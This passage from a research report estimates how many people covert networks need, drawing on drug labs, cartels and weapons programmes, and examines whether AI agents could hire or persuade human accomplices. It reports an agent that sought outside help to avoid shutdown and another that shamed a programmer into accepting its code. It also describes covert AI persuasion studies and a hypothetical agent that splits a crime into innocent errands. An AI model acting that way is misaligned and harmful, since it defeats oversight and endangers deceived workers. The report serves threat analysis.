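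Investigators learned of the laboratory from the drug itself before any of these people revealed it. In 2005 James DeFrancesco, a DEA chemist in Chicago, tested samples and concluded that the fentanyl came from a clandestine laboratory, not from stolen medical supplies. His tests could not show where the laboratory was, and police found it only after the tip, about nine months after the drug began turning up in the Midwest.

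### Pickard's LSD group

William Leonard Pickard's group made LSD in the western United States in the late 1990s. Court records describe its members in some detail because one of them went to the authorities. *United States of America v. Clyde Apperson* (Briscoe, 2006), the appeal judgment, describes Pickard as the chemist and Clyde Apperson as the person who set up the laboratory and took it apart when the group moved. Alfred Savinelli, who owned a business in New Mexico, helped to obtain glassware and chemicals, for which Pickard paid him more than $300,000 between 1995 and 1999. Gordon Todd Skinner joined in February 1998. He helped to launder the money and set up covert communications, and later looked for premises. The judgment also mentions a main distributor and a source of ingredients.

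That makes about six people, not counting dealers further down the chain. Most of them must have been accomplices, although the two suppliers might have believed a cover story. Skinner contacted the DEA in October 2000. At the time, the laboratory was packed in containers at a former missile base he owned in Kansas, and police arrested Pickard and Apperson within weeks. Skinner's work required no chemistry, but he still had to know what the group was doing. So an organiser who tells only the technical specialists may still be exposed by whoever handles the money and the premises.

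DEA's *Pickard And Apperson Sentenced On LSD Charges* (2003) says that the two men were responsible for most of the LSD sold in the United States, and that its availability fell by 95 percent in the two years after their arrest. If this is right, half a dozen people supplied most of the US market. Lucid News' *LSD Chemist And Psychedelic Icon William Leonard Pickard To Be Released* (2020) reports that Pickard denied the 95 percent claim, and the DEA's press release does not explain how the drop was measured.

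LSD use did collapse. According to a 2004 article in Slate, 6.6 percent of American high-school seniors said in 2001 that they had taken the drug in the past year, but only 1.9 percent said so in 2003, a fall of about 70 percent. Emergency-room mentions of LSD fell from around 2,500 every six months to fewer than 500 in the first half of 2002. Peter Reuter, a drug policy researcher at the University of Maryland, told Slate, "This isn't a trend. This is an event." Both falls are smaller than 95 percent, but they measure use rather than availability.

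It is harder to say how much the arrests contributed. Users reported paying up to $20 for a dose that used to cost $5, and young people did not disapprove of LSD more than before, which suggests that supply fell rather than demand. But the rock band Phish stopped touring at the end of 2000, within weeks of the arrests. Its concerts, like those of the Grateful Dead before 1995, had brought buyers and dealers together. Losing these meeting places would also have made LSD scarce and expensive for users, so the higher prices fit either explanation. Slate considers the arrests the better explanation.

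The size of the seizure is also weak evidence of how much the group had sold in earlier years, because it reflects only the stock on hand when police arrived. The DEA announced 41.3 kilograms of LSD, and the appeal court repeated the figure in 2006. Erowid's *William Leonard Pickard*, a page on a drug information site, reports that a DEA chemist had testified to only 198.9 grams of actual LSD, about 0.5% of the announced amount. The larger figure probably includes everything the LSD was mixed with.

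The DEA said that officers had seized only four complete LSD laboratories in the agency's history, three of them linked to Pickard and Apperson. The two men may have dominated production, or other producers may have been better at hiding. Other producers probably existed, because according to an American analysis summarised by NCJRS (1995), relatively small organisations based in California had controlled production and evaded the police for more than two decades. The police knew from the drug on the street that such groups existed, and roughly where they were based, but could not catch them. This makes the analysis useful evidence about the covert producers who rarely appear in case files.

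Pickard's group was therefore probably a major producer, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as 95 percent. The DEA's 2025 fact sheet, *D-Lysergic Acid Diethylamide (LSD)*, repeats the old claim but also says that availability has increased significantly in the last decade. If the arrests caused the shortage, the market took years to replace a few skilled people.

### How many people work for the cartels

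The cartels seem to replace their losses much faster. *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, Science, 2023) estimates that the country's cartels had 175,000 members in 2022 (range 160,000 to 185,000), up from 115,000 in 2012. It counts 150 cartels, and the ten largest have more than half the members.

Nobody has a membership list, so the researchers worked backwards from the number of people the cartels lose. Their model describes how the size of each cartel changes over time:

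dCᵢ/dt = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θ Σⱼ SᵢⱼCᵢCⱼ − ωCᵢ²

Cᵢ is the size of cartel i, and C is the total size of all cartels. The first term is recruitment, which grows in proportion to the cartel's size. The second is imprisonment, which the model divides among the cartels according to their size. The third is deaths in fights with other cartels, where Sᵢⱼ is how fiercely cartels i and j fight each other. The last term covers dropouts and internal splits, which affect large cartels more.

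Mexico publishes figures for killings, missing people and imprisonments, but they rarely show who belonged to a cartel. The researchers assumed that cartel members accounted for 10 percent of the people killed or missing and 5 percent of those imprisoned. They then looked for the values of ρ, η, θ and ω that brought the model's losses closest to the resulting estimates.

According to the published abstract, as given by the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where Prieto-Curiel works, the cartels must recruit 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse. The study's figures for 2021 suggest they could manage with fewer. The cartels recruited 19,300 people that year, or about 370 a week, and lost 6,500 in fighting and 5,700 to prison. About 235 recruits a week would have replaced those losses. The study puts the net gain for the year at roughly 7,000, which is about what remains after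 subtracting those losses from the recruits, so very few members can have dropped out. The 370 therefore looks more like an estimate of how many people the cartels recruited each week than of how many they needed.

The mathematician Raul Rojas raises a more basic problem with the total in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law* (2023). Rojas adds up the equation for all the cartels, leaving out the small last term, so the change in total membership equals recruits minus prisoners minus deaths. If cartels lose 1,000 people a year and stay the same size, they must be recruiting 1,000 a year. But that could be 1 percent of 100,000 members or 2 percent of 50,000, and the losses alone don't determine which. The researchers had to choose a starting size for 2012, which Rojas says was simply a guess.

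He also objects to the 10 and 5 percent shares, which he thinks nobody could derive from official statistics. The range of 160,000 to 185,000 comes from varying the assumed losses by about a fifth in either direction, which is a narrow test when the shares are themselves guesses. The model also requires values for the hostility between every pair of cartels, and the researchers derived all 22,350 of them from incomplete reports of rivalries and alliances.

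Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and Beau Kilmer were more favourable in a commentary for Science, *Modeling cartel size to inform violence reduction in Mexico* (2023). As quoted by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, they credited the study with the first systematic estimates of total cartel employment; previously there were only "expert guesses" about a few large cartels. But they too were puzzled by how the estimated total responded to changes in the two assumed shares.

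Rojas's argument seems right, so the total is only a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. The recruitment figure is slightly more reliable, because if the cartels are not shrinking, they must recruit at least enough people to replace their losses. But the estimate of those losses depends on the same two guesses.

*Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work* (Prieto-Curiel, 2025) estimates that cartels had about 183,000 members in 2025 and recruited some 20,500 people that year. These figures build on the earlier estimates, so they don't independently confirm them. The ages of members killed or imprisoned in the model matched official records well, which supports its assumptions about members' ages but not about their number.

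The follow-up also projects that, of men born in 1990 who join a cartel, 41 percent will die by homicide, 34 percent will go to prison, and the rest will retire without being jailed. Those imprisoned are jailed almost ten years after joining, on average. A cartel that can offer money or use force has a much larger pool of recruits than Aum, whose leaders depended on believers they could not easily replace. Prieto-Curiel describes both forced and financially driven recruitment in an interview with AS/COA, an organisation that covers politics and business in the Americas.

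None of this shows how many people make drugs. Cartels also extort money, kidnap people and steal fuel, and the model does not count chemists separately from lookouts. Dividing the cartels' drug output by 175,000 members would therefore not give a useful estimate of the labour a laboratory needs.

### What recent indictments show about roles

Criminal charges give a better idea of the different jobs, although they are allegations and rarely include the number of people who worked in a laboratory. In 2023 the Justice Department charged leaders of the Sinaloa Cartel and 25 other people. The leaders included three of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán's sons, whose faction is known as the Chapitos. The department described the targets as the cartel's "entire fentanyl infrastructure", including armed enforcers, laboratory operators and traffickers.

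On 19 January 2026, Mexican authorities arrested Ivan Valerio Sainz Salazar, whom American prosecutors accuse of producing fentanyl for the Chapitos. Fox News reports that they also arrested several alleged associates. When it announced the charges, the Justice Department alleged that gunmen with military-grade weapons protected the Chapitos' business. If Sainz Salazar's production was anything like the "millions" of pills in the charges, he must have had more help than those associates, but the number of people arrested includes only those who were there.

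The Justice Department's *Two Mexican Nationals Transferred from Mexico to the United States* names Carlos Alberto Guerrero Mercado and Guillermo Isaias Perez Parra, who face charges of conspiring to make fentanyl, distribute controlled chemicals and launder money. Producing a drug and dealing in its ingredients are separate jobs, but prosecutors think the same people were involved in both. If they are right, counting one person for each job would make the group look larger than it was.

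Protection may need more people than either job. In the case covered by Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago indictment*, prosecutors say one trafficker employed dozens of gunmen to guard his operation and the leaders of his faction. Selling also takes many people. The Durango Herald reports charges against 17 people in a distribution ring that allegedly worked in New Mexico, Arizona, Nevada and Utah. Attorney General Pamela Bondi called the case the "largest fentanyl bust in our nation's history". The ring may have included people who weren't charged, and none of the charges the Herald lists is for making the drug.

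### Hidden and tolerated production

The agents who raided Valdez's company came armed for a battle but met a bespectacled man in a golf shirt. Apart from the front company, he seems to have had no protection. Pickard's group moved its laboratory between states and used covert communications. Both groups depended on concealment, and their laboratories stopped operating once the police found them.

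A cartel can keep producing drugs after people find out. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues describe cartels that have infiltrated institutions by corrupting politicians and members of the justice system. Rojas wrote in 2023 that Mexico's government showed cartels "implicit tolerance", letting them operate as long as they did not attack the military or cause too many civilian casualties. In a town where the cartel is the strongest armed force, residents and honest local police officers may know which building is used to make drugs but have nobody they can safely tell.

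Neighbours who know about a laboratory but are too frightened to act do not count as exposure. A police commander who takes money to leave the laboratory alone doesn't either, because he is a knowing participant, like any Pakistani officer who knowingly let Khan's crates leave, and with protectors like him a network does not have to hide from the people best placed to stop it.

Production is seldom entirely hidden or entirely tolerated. Mexican authorities do arrest producers, as Sainz Salazar's case shows, and AS/COA notes that President Claudia Sheinbaum's government points to its arrests, drug seizures and captures of cartel leaders. A producer with friends in the local police may still have to hide from the army, rival cartels and American investigators. Producers who pay officials also have to keep the payments secret, so a laboratory that the whole town knows about can still depend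 on a much smaller group keeping secret who protects it.

For these reasons the cartels are poor evidence of how many people can keep a secret. Everybody knows the cartels exist, so the fact that 175,000 people can take part in them for years doesn't show that a hidden network could survive with thousands of members. For the same reason, the arrest of thousands of cartel members each year doesn't show that large secrets leak. The cartels' size is also a poor guide to the minimum number of people needed to make synthetic drugs, since the Toluca laboratory apparently managed with four or five.

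The small laboratories are much better evidence, but Valdez and Pickard could keep their own groups small because other people already sold illegal drugs and had customers waiting. Neither had to build a sales network, and most of the people who sold their product probably never knew their names. Someone secretly making a different product could manage with as few people only if the product needed no such distribution or somebody else already provided it.

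To operate without much concealment, cartels need gunmen, recruits to replace members who die or go to prison, and officials willing to ignore their crimes. These officials are accomplices too, but an estimate based on deaths and imprisonments among cartel members leaves most of them out.

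## AI agents that hire and persuade people

In February 2026 a start-up called RentAHuman opened an online marketplace where AI agents can hire people for errands. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as email or a payment card. Within two weeks the company reported 539,000 registered workers, about three times the estimated membership of Mexico's cartels, though very few of the workers seem to have been hired.

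An AI system can enlist a person in four ways, and each needs its own evidence. It can hire someone for an ordinary job with no hidden purpose. It can hire someone under a false description, as Tahir did when he told the Malaysian factory that its parts were for the oil and gas industry. It can persuade someone to hold a view. Or it can recruit a lasting accomplice, who knows the real purpose and keeps working. A covert industrial network mostly needs deceived workers and lasting accomplices, but the best evidence about AI concerns ordinary hiring and changes of opinion.

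### What RentAHuman's records contain

RentAHuman works much like other websites for odd jobs. A customer describes a task, people apply, and the platform holds the payment until the customer approves proof of the work. But on RentAHuman, software can do the customer's part without anyone opening a web page.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 jobs that were publicly visible on 20 February. Each record has a code showing how the customer connected. Of these jobs, 204 came through the website and 99 through programmatic channels. Those 99 comprised 52 through an API, which is an interface for software, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside services.

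AIs may not have posted all 99 jobs, because a person can use either programmatic channel, as Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge. They therefore looked for signs of automation. The median gap between programmatic posts was four minutes, compared with 34 minutes on the website, and one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Many posts had nearly identical titles. One series told workers to submit their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake a person would probably have noticed.

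This is good evidence that software sent many of the posts, but it doesn't show that an AI decided what to ask for, because a person can write a short script that sends twenty advertisements. Posts by AIs can also be missed, because an AI operating an ordinary web browser would count as a website user.

One of the study's examples shows how hard it is to tell whether a person is involved in an agent's request. With "no apparent human review", an agent asked for someone to deliver a drink in Barcelona at an exact time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes what seems to be the same post, which asks for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a private club. David had to be at the door to receive it, so he presumably knew about the arrangement.

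Most of the jobs had no worker. On the day of the download, 168 were still open and 50 were marked "cancelled", together 72 percent of all jobs. Customers had closed 37 as completed, but the records listed no worker for 35 of these.

Some of the 303 jobs had places for hundreds of people to do the same small task, which brought the total to 12,049 places. The study gives conflicting figures for how many were filled. One table gives 0.8 percent, while the text mentions 295 filled places, which would be 2.4 percent. The text also gives 97.4 percent as the share of jobs that were at least partly filled, but this seems to come from dividing the 295 filled places by the 303 jobs.

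Someone may have done the work even when a place on a job is recorded as unfilled. One of the researchers applied for a job that offered money for following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot. Nobody accepted the application or paid the researcher, but the page gained a follower. If this was common, the records leave out some small jobs that people did for nothing.

Excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars each, the median price was $25 per worker. More than a third of the jobs paid under $10, and workers could do more than nine in ten of them remotely. None of the jobs that Mehta and Deshkumar describe resembles the precision work of the Malaysian machinists.

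RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, claimed more than 787,000 profiles in early December 2026 but gave no number of completed jobs. The platform had more than half a million sign-ups in its first two weeks, but only about 250,000 in the next nine months. These sign-ups are easy to mistake for a workforce, as in a June article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *700 ألف موظف يعملون لدى رجل الأعمال "الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which said in its headline that 700,000 employees were working for AI.

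Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile of a start-up that Y Combinator funds, lists a team of three. In the profile, the company describes trials in real businesses, including data collection for robotics firms and a laundromat managed by an AI. AI agents therefore seem to have hired people for ordinary jobs, although this is the company's account of its own product. The company's home page now invites both people and agents to post tasks, so a count of completed jobs would not show how many an AI had commissioned.

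### Dishonest jobs and deceived workers

For Mehta and Deshkumar's study, two coders separately read all 303 jobs and marked those that looked like a security risk. They mostly agreed, and sorted the marked jobs into six types, including opening accounts in bulk, standing in for someone else at work, and checking facts about places or people. The researchers then wrote seven simple screening rules, based on features such as keywords, price and the number of places, and applied them to the same jobs. The rules flagged 52 jobs, about one in six, and the coders considered only one of these harmless.

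This shows that the platform could have caught crude abuse with little effort, and apparently it wasn't trying. It is a less useful measure of how much abuse there was. The six types add up to only 35 jobs, but the rules found 51, and the study does not explain the difference. The researchers also tested the rules on jobs they already knew, which makes the rules look more accurate than they would be on new ones. The types are also broad. The security risks include the Pepsi delivery and seven jobs that involved phoning a public library, at least one of them to check its opening hours.

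Some of the plainly dishonest jobs revealed their purpose in the description. One advertisement sought someone to impersonate another person in job interviews and asked for "discretion", and a related one drew 72 applications. Anyone who took such a job would have knowingly taken part in fraud. But the advertisement came through the website, so a person probably wrote it. The applications are also weak evidence of willingness, since some people apply out of curiosity, as the researcher with the Instagram page did.

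There is less evidence of an AI hiring someone by lying about the job. The platform did misinform workers about who was hiring them. According to Mehta and Deshkumar, it labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 from programmatic channels. The label looks like a default setting rather than a deception by any AI. The calls to the library are closer to the historical pattern, because the workers knew what to ask but not why anyone wanted the answer, though the purpose may have been entirely innocent.

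### Who is guilty if the worker didn't know

Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, asks whom British courts could convict if an AI agent organised a crime through taskers. Someone who helps with a crime is guilty as an accessory only if they intended to help and knew "the essential matters" that made it a crime. Someone who unknowingly carries out a crime for somebody else is an innocent agent, and whoever used them is guilty instead. In a case Krook gives as an example, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife.

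An AI agent could compartmentalize a criminal plan by splitting it into errands that are each legal and giving them to different people. People who knew only their own errand would be innocent agents, but there may be nobody for the guilt to pass to. The law treats an AI as software, which cannot have a guilty mind. The user may have asked for something legal, and the developer may not have foreseen what the agent would do. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by machines that nobody fully controls.

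Krook shows the size of the gap by working through five scenarios, assessing the liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the tasker in each. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on things such as knowledge or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. This count overstates the gap, because five of the nine are the AI agent, which no court can convict, and because a crime can still be punished when one of the parties is innocent.

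The liability gap is widest in the scenario closest to a misaligned AI. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to found the company and organise its meetings. In Krook's analysis, the user, the developer and the AI all escape liability, so whether anyone is liable depends on what the hired people knew.

Krook thinks a tasker who suspects a crime and decides not to ask may be guilty through wilful ignorance, which puts the legal line close to this report's definition of an accomplice. He would also require taskers to check suspicious instructions, and would hold both taskers and users strictly liable (without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge. This resembles the "reason to know" standard in export laws. It seems harsh on somebody earning $25 for an errand, but it would give taskers a reason to ask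 questions, which the Malaysian factory never did.

The gap probably matters more for deterring such crimes than for discovering them. A tasker who faces no legal risk has no reason to hide from the police who hired him, although he may know only an account name.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

In text conversations about British policy questions, AI systems changed more opinions than elite debaters did, four of whom were former world champions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from four experiments with 6,923 people.

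In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional fundraisers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about a neutral topic, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The effect on donations didn't last. When the researchers gave returning participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. The AI's effect on opinions lasted slightly better, but among people who answered again after five to ten months, it had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9.

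The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies in the debating experiments averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which partners had told them more falsehoods. This suggests that many workers would believe a false job description, at least if the conversation were their only evidence, though a machinist handling the part may notice that its shape doesn't match the description.

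Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to everyday use than a 15-minute conversation with a chatbot that is trying to change someone's mind. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The rest kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

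The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight covert weeks moved it by 0.034, about a tenth as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would shift the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert weeks by 1 point, which is well within the margin of error.

Part of the explanation is that the covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage suitable conversations, but 40 percent of the group still never saw the message. But more exposure did not seem to help. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, and their opinions moved no further.

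Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that their instructions were deliberately restrained, and that a company could train a model to be more persuasive.

The method that worked was the open approach, which is risky for anyone recruiting for a secret project because each person who refuses has heard the offer.

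Neither experiment measured whether people would join a serious crime. The donors gave part of a small bonus to a well-known charity, and the voters answered questions about a policy. Nobody had to break the law, risk prison or keep a secret from their family for months. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation low-stakes. So the 21 pence result doesn't show that an AI could recruit accomplices three times as well as a human criminal.

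The weak results also offer little reassurance, because both experiments report averages and a recruiter may need only a few people. An approach that fails with almost everyone might still get one person in 10,000 to agree, and neither experiment had that many participants.

### Winning a lasting accomplice

The closest case Krook describes is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man arrested in 2021 in the grounds of a royal residence, where he had gone with a crossbow to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot on the companion app Replika about his plan, and it replied approvingly. According to Krook, the judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. The case is serious evidence that a chatbot can strengthen someone's resolve, but Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, which was not recruiting him for a project of its own.

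Other AI agents have asked strangers for help or put pressure on them. In an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis, an agent called Cass had email, social media accounts and a payment card. The team told Cass they would switch it off and erase its memory unless its online mug shop made a sale by 9 a.m. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports that Cass told a newspaper's technology editor about the deadline and approached the Science Museum in London. Cass sold nothing. Krook mentions another agent that published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer, who wrote about the incident publicly, thought the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

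Cass would also have been bad at organising anything secret. Fry joined its group chat under another name, posing as an engineer. The team had told Cass not to share anything sensitive with this engineer, but Fry talked it into handing over its passwords, which Cass then posted on a public website. This was one agent in an informal test, so it is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do.

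None of these cases involves a person who knowingly worked for an AI on a secret project for months, although such a person might exist undiscovered. But the historical cases suggest that keeping an accomplice takes more than a persuasive conversation. Shared guilt helped keep Aum's inner circle together, and Geiges kept working for Khan's network partly to protect his job and pension.

A tasker on a $25 errand has no pension to lose, so he can stop if he works out what he is helping with. He is less likely than Geiges to work it out, because he sees so little of the operation. Online hiring might therefore make it much easier to replace the unwitting workers in the historical counts than to replace the accomplices. An AI that employed the same people for years would have more leverage over them, but by December 2026 RentAHuman had been open for only ten months.

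## How many people each network needed, compared

People who didn't know what they were working on did nearly all the work in the Malaysian centrifuge factory and almost none in Pickard's LSD group. Their share of the work matters if AI agents can easily hire such people.

In the table, "all hands" means everyone who worked on making or supplying the product, whatever they knew. Counted figures come from named people or staff numbers in the records, and estimated figures come from a source's estimate or rough arithmetic. Frans van Anraat and the head of Imhausen-Chemie are listed as organisers because each ran his own supply operation, although both served another country's weapons programme. The rows for the two drug laboratories leave out the dealers.

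| Network | Organisers | Other knowing participants | All hands | Years active | Delivered | State protection | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's foreign sales | 2 to 7 (estimated) | 13 to 18 (counted, some disputed) | About 300 (estimated) | 1987–2003 | Centrifuges and parts, but no working plant | Strong in Pakistan | Intelligence agencies, probably helped by an insider |
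| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Unknown | Most of about 400 (estimated) | At least 650 (estimated) | 1971–1989 | Six nuclear devices | Full | Satellite photographs, 1977 |
| Aum's chemical weapons | 2 to 7 (estimated) | 13 to more than 100 (estimated) | 100 to 120 (estimated) | 1993–1995 | Small batches of sarin | None, but police hesitated | Soil samples, 1994 |
| Iraq's chemical weapons | Unknown | Most of about 860 (estimated) | 1,500 to 2,000 (estimated) | 1981–1991 | Thousands of tons of chemical agents, mainly mustard gas | Full | Public knowledge by 1986 |
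| Van Anraat's trade | 1 (counted) | 2 to 5 (estimated) | Unknown | 1985–1988 | At least 1,116 tons of a precursor | Only from his customer | American investigation |
| Imhausen-Chemie at Rabta | 1 (counted) | At least 3 (counted) | Several hundred (estimated) | 1984–1989 | A factory that may have run | Only from its customer | Leaked intelligence reports, 1989 |
| Toluca fentanyl laboratory | 1 or 2 (estimated) | 2 to 4 (estimated) | 4 or 5 (counted) | 2005–2006 | 5 to 10 kg, by the chemist's account | None known | Drug samples, then a tip |
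| Pickard's LSD group | 1 or 2 (estimated) | 4 or 5 (estimated) | About 6 (counted) | About 1995–2000 | Probably much of the American supply | None | An insider, 2000 |
| Mexican cartels | Unknown | About 175,000 members (estimated) | Unknown | Still active | Drugs, among other business | Bribed officials | Never hidden |

### Where the estimates come from

Nobody has counted the workforce behind Khan's Libyan order, so the figure of 300 is an estimate scaled up from SCOPE, the Malaysian factory. SCOPE had at most about 45 people and was to make up to 15 percent of the components. At that rate, making all the components would have taken at least 300 people. Investigators identified six workshops, which would have employed 270 people if each were SCOPE's size. Both estimates assume that the other workshops resembled SCOPE, which made the easier parts.

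The South African total combines the 400 or so people who worked on the weapons over the programme's lifetime with the 250 at the enrichment plant. It is a minimum because it leaves out suppliers and anyone who left the plant before the count. In Iraq, about 860 of the workers had doctorates or worked as engineers or as technicians running the equipment, and most of them probably knew what they were making.

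Aum had at least 20 accomplices. Up to seven could count as organisers (Asahara and the six leaders with technical training), which leaves at least 13 others. The upper figure also includes the factory's staff.

One to seven people ran each private operation, apart from the cartels. The drug laboratories and van Anraat's trade had two to five other knowing participants, Khan's foreign sales had 13 to 18, and the two state programmes had hundreds. Counting everyone involved, the totals range from four people at Toluca to 2,000 in Iraq, so an average would be useless for a threat model.

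### The pyramid and the cases that don't fit it

Of the networks compared here, Khan's foreign sales come closest to a pyramid, with a handful of organisers, tens of knowing participants, and hundreds or more people who didn't know. Even so, 13 to 18 knowing participants is low for "tens", and the number of unwitting workers is extrapolated from one factory. Rabta may also fit this pattern, if the courts missed a dozen or more people who knew. The other networks are hard to reconcile with it.

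The drug laboratories had no bottom layer of unwitting workers. Everyone close to the work knew, or very probably knew, that it was illegal, and the whole production team was small enough to fit in a van. In the state programmes, by contrast, hundreds of people knew about the work. Everyone at the South African weapons factory held a top secret clearance, so even the secretaries and guards were probably accomplices. Whether Aum fits the pyramid depends on how many of those 100 factory workers knew.

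Diviák (2019), in *Criminal networks*, used nineteen court records to reconstruct the Czech "methanol affair", in which a group sold spirits mixed with poisonous methanol. He found 32 people who knew they were dealing in illegal drink. Only two of them could make the mixture, and the other 30 were there mainly to store, move and sell it. Similarly, far more people sold Toluca's fentanyl than made it.

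So the pyramid describes only operations in which a private group orders unusual goods from ordinary companies. An analyst who applied it more widely would greatly overestimate how many people a small laboratory needs and greatly underestimate how many accomplices a government programme needs.

### What moves the number

Pickard needed about six people to make LSD, while the Libyan order required about a million centrifuge parts. Complexity explains much of the difference between these projects, but quantity matters too. Five people in Aum's laboratory could make sarin by the kilogram. When the group's leaders wanted 70 tonnes, they assigned about 100 people to the work and got nothing usable.

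Buying something ready-made mostly moves the people needed to make it onto somebody else's payroll, which leaves the organiser with fewer people to find, manage and deceive. Van Anraat's customers didn't need their own thiodiglycol factory because American and Japanese manufacturers already had them. The workers in those factories were as necessary to Iraq's mustard gas as anyone at Samarra, but no count includes them. When a part isn't for sale, somebody inside has to make it. South Africa's enrichment plant needed a seal where a rotating shaft entered a compressor, and ISIS reports that the staff couldn't get one abroad and had to solve the problem themselves.

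State protection allowed South Africa and Iraq to have hundreds of accomplices, but it can also reduce the number of people a network needs. While Khan ran his laboratory in Pakistan, he could sell centrifuges that the state had already paid for. Breivik and Toft describe the Malaysian factory as a substitute that the network set up once he was no longer there. After he lost his position, the network therefore had to find about 45 more workers, nearly all of them unwitting.

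The need for a scarce skill affects who must know the purpose of the work more than it affects how many people are needed. Valdez and Pickard each did work that might otherwise have taken a team, but neither could have done the chemistry without knowing what it was for. Where the skilled step is small and the rest is routine, as at SCOPE, two to four people who know the purpose may be enough to direct 40 unwitting workers.

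The longer a network runs, the more people it needs, because members leave and the organiser has to replace them. South African weapons staff stayed for seven and a half years on average, so a post that lasted 15 years would have needed two people. At the Hanford plutonium works, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month. That implies an average stay of about five months, so keeping one post filled for two years took about five people. If former members might talk, turnover like Hanford's is much worse for a network than turnover like South Africa's, even if the number of jobs is the same.

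A long project may also need people whose job is partly to keep the others from leaving. An Armscor official told ISIS that research on more advanced weapons helped keep the scientists and technicians interested in the simpler ones they were already making.

### Friends, relatives and colleagues

In a 1981 article, the sociologist Bonnie Erickson defined a secret society as "a persisting pattern of relationship which links participants in secret activities". Researchers usually cite her for the idea that such societies grow out of ties that predate the secret, because people facing serious risk recruit those they already trust. *Covert networks* (Oliver, 2014), a review of the field, reports that many researchers have since adopted this idea but have little data to test it with.

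Khan's network fits Erickson's account. Breivik and Toft call it a web of friends, friends of friends, business partners and family. The Tinners were a father and two sons, and Heinz Mebus had known Khan since their student days. Khan reportedly treated Tahir like a son and paid for his wedding in Dubai, the only time most of the network's main figures were in one place. Aum is an even clearer case, since its accomplices were already believers when they began making weapons.

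Other cases fit only if a job counts as a prior tie. Geiges worked for Wisser, and the three convicted Rabta managers worked for Hippenstiel-Imhausen. South Africa relied on security vetting and on employment contracts, which can replace friendship when a government can enforce them. If colleagues, relatives, fellow believers and vetted employees all count as prior ties, it is hard to imagine a network that would contradict the theory. The theory more usefully implies that an organiser who recruits only from a trusted circle is limited to the skills its members have, which is how a man trained in landscape planning became one of Aum's scientific leaders.

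Prior ties also make compartmentation harder, because friends in different parts of an operation can compare what they know. Crossley gives the example of the Provisional IRA, the Irish republican armed group, which tried to divide itself into separate cells in the early 1970s. According to insiders, members of different cells often already knew one another. Khan's main associates could have had the same problem after the wedding. Taskers hired separately online would not have this problem if they started and remained strangers.

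### Price-fixing and complicated secrets

Baker and Faulkner (1993), in *The Social Organization of Conspiracy*, studied three conspiracies in which American makers of heavy electrical equipment fixed the prices of switchgear, transformers and turbines in the 1950s. Baker and Faulkner used archives to reconstruct who had communicated with whom, and concluded that the need for concealment had shaped these networks more than the need for efficiency.

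The product still affected how each conspiracy was organised. According to Open Science ASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, the switchgear and transformer conspiracies dealt with fairly routine orders and were decentralised, with a buffer between senior and junior staff. The turbine conspiracy required more complicated decisions and was the most centralised. Theories of legal business predict the reverse, that firms handling complicated information work best when they decentralise. Baker and Faulkner's explanation is that complex decisions made in secret require top executives to meet face to face.

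The Khan network supports part of this. Making a component from a supplied drawing is routine, so the workshops could work separately and most of their staff could remain ignorant. Turning a million components into a working plant would have been complicated and required people who understood the whole design, but the network never got that far. Aum is a reason not to read too much into the turbine result. Its leaders tightly controlled a complicated factory, and that control contributed to the factory's failure because Tsuchiya's rank was too low for his technical objections to prevail.

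Price-fixing is also an unusual secret because the factories made the same turbines they would have made anyway, so the conspirators did not need to deceive their machinists about the product. The study provides evidence about how people who know a secret organize themselves, but little about how many unwitting workers a hidden factory would need.

### Efficiency against security

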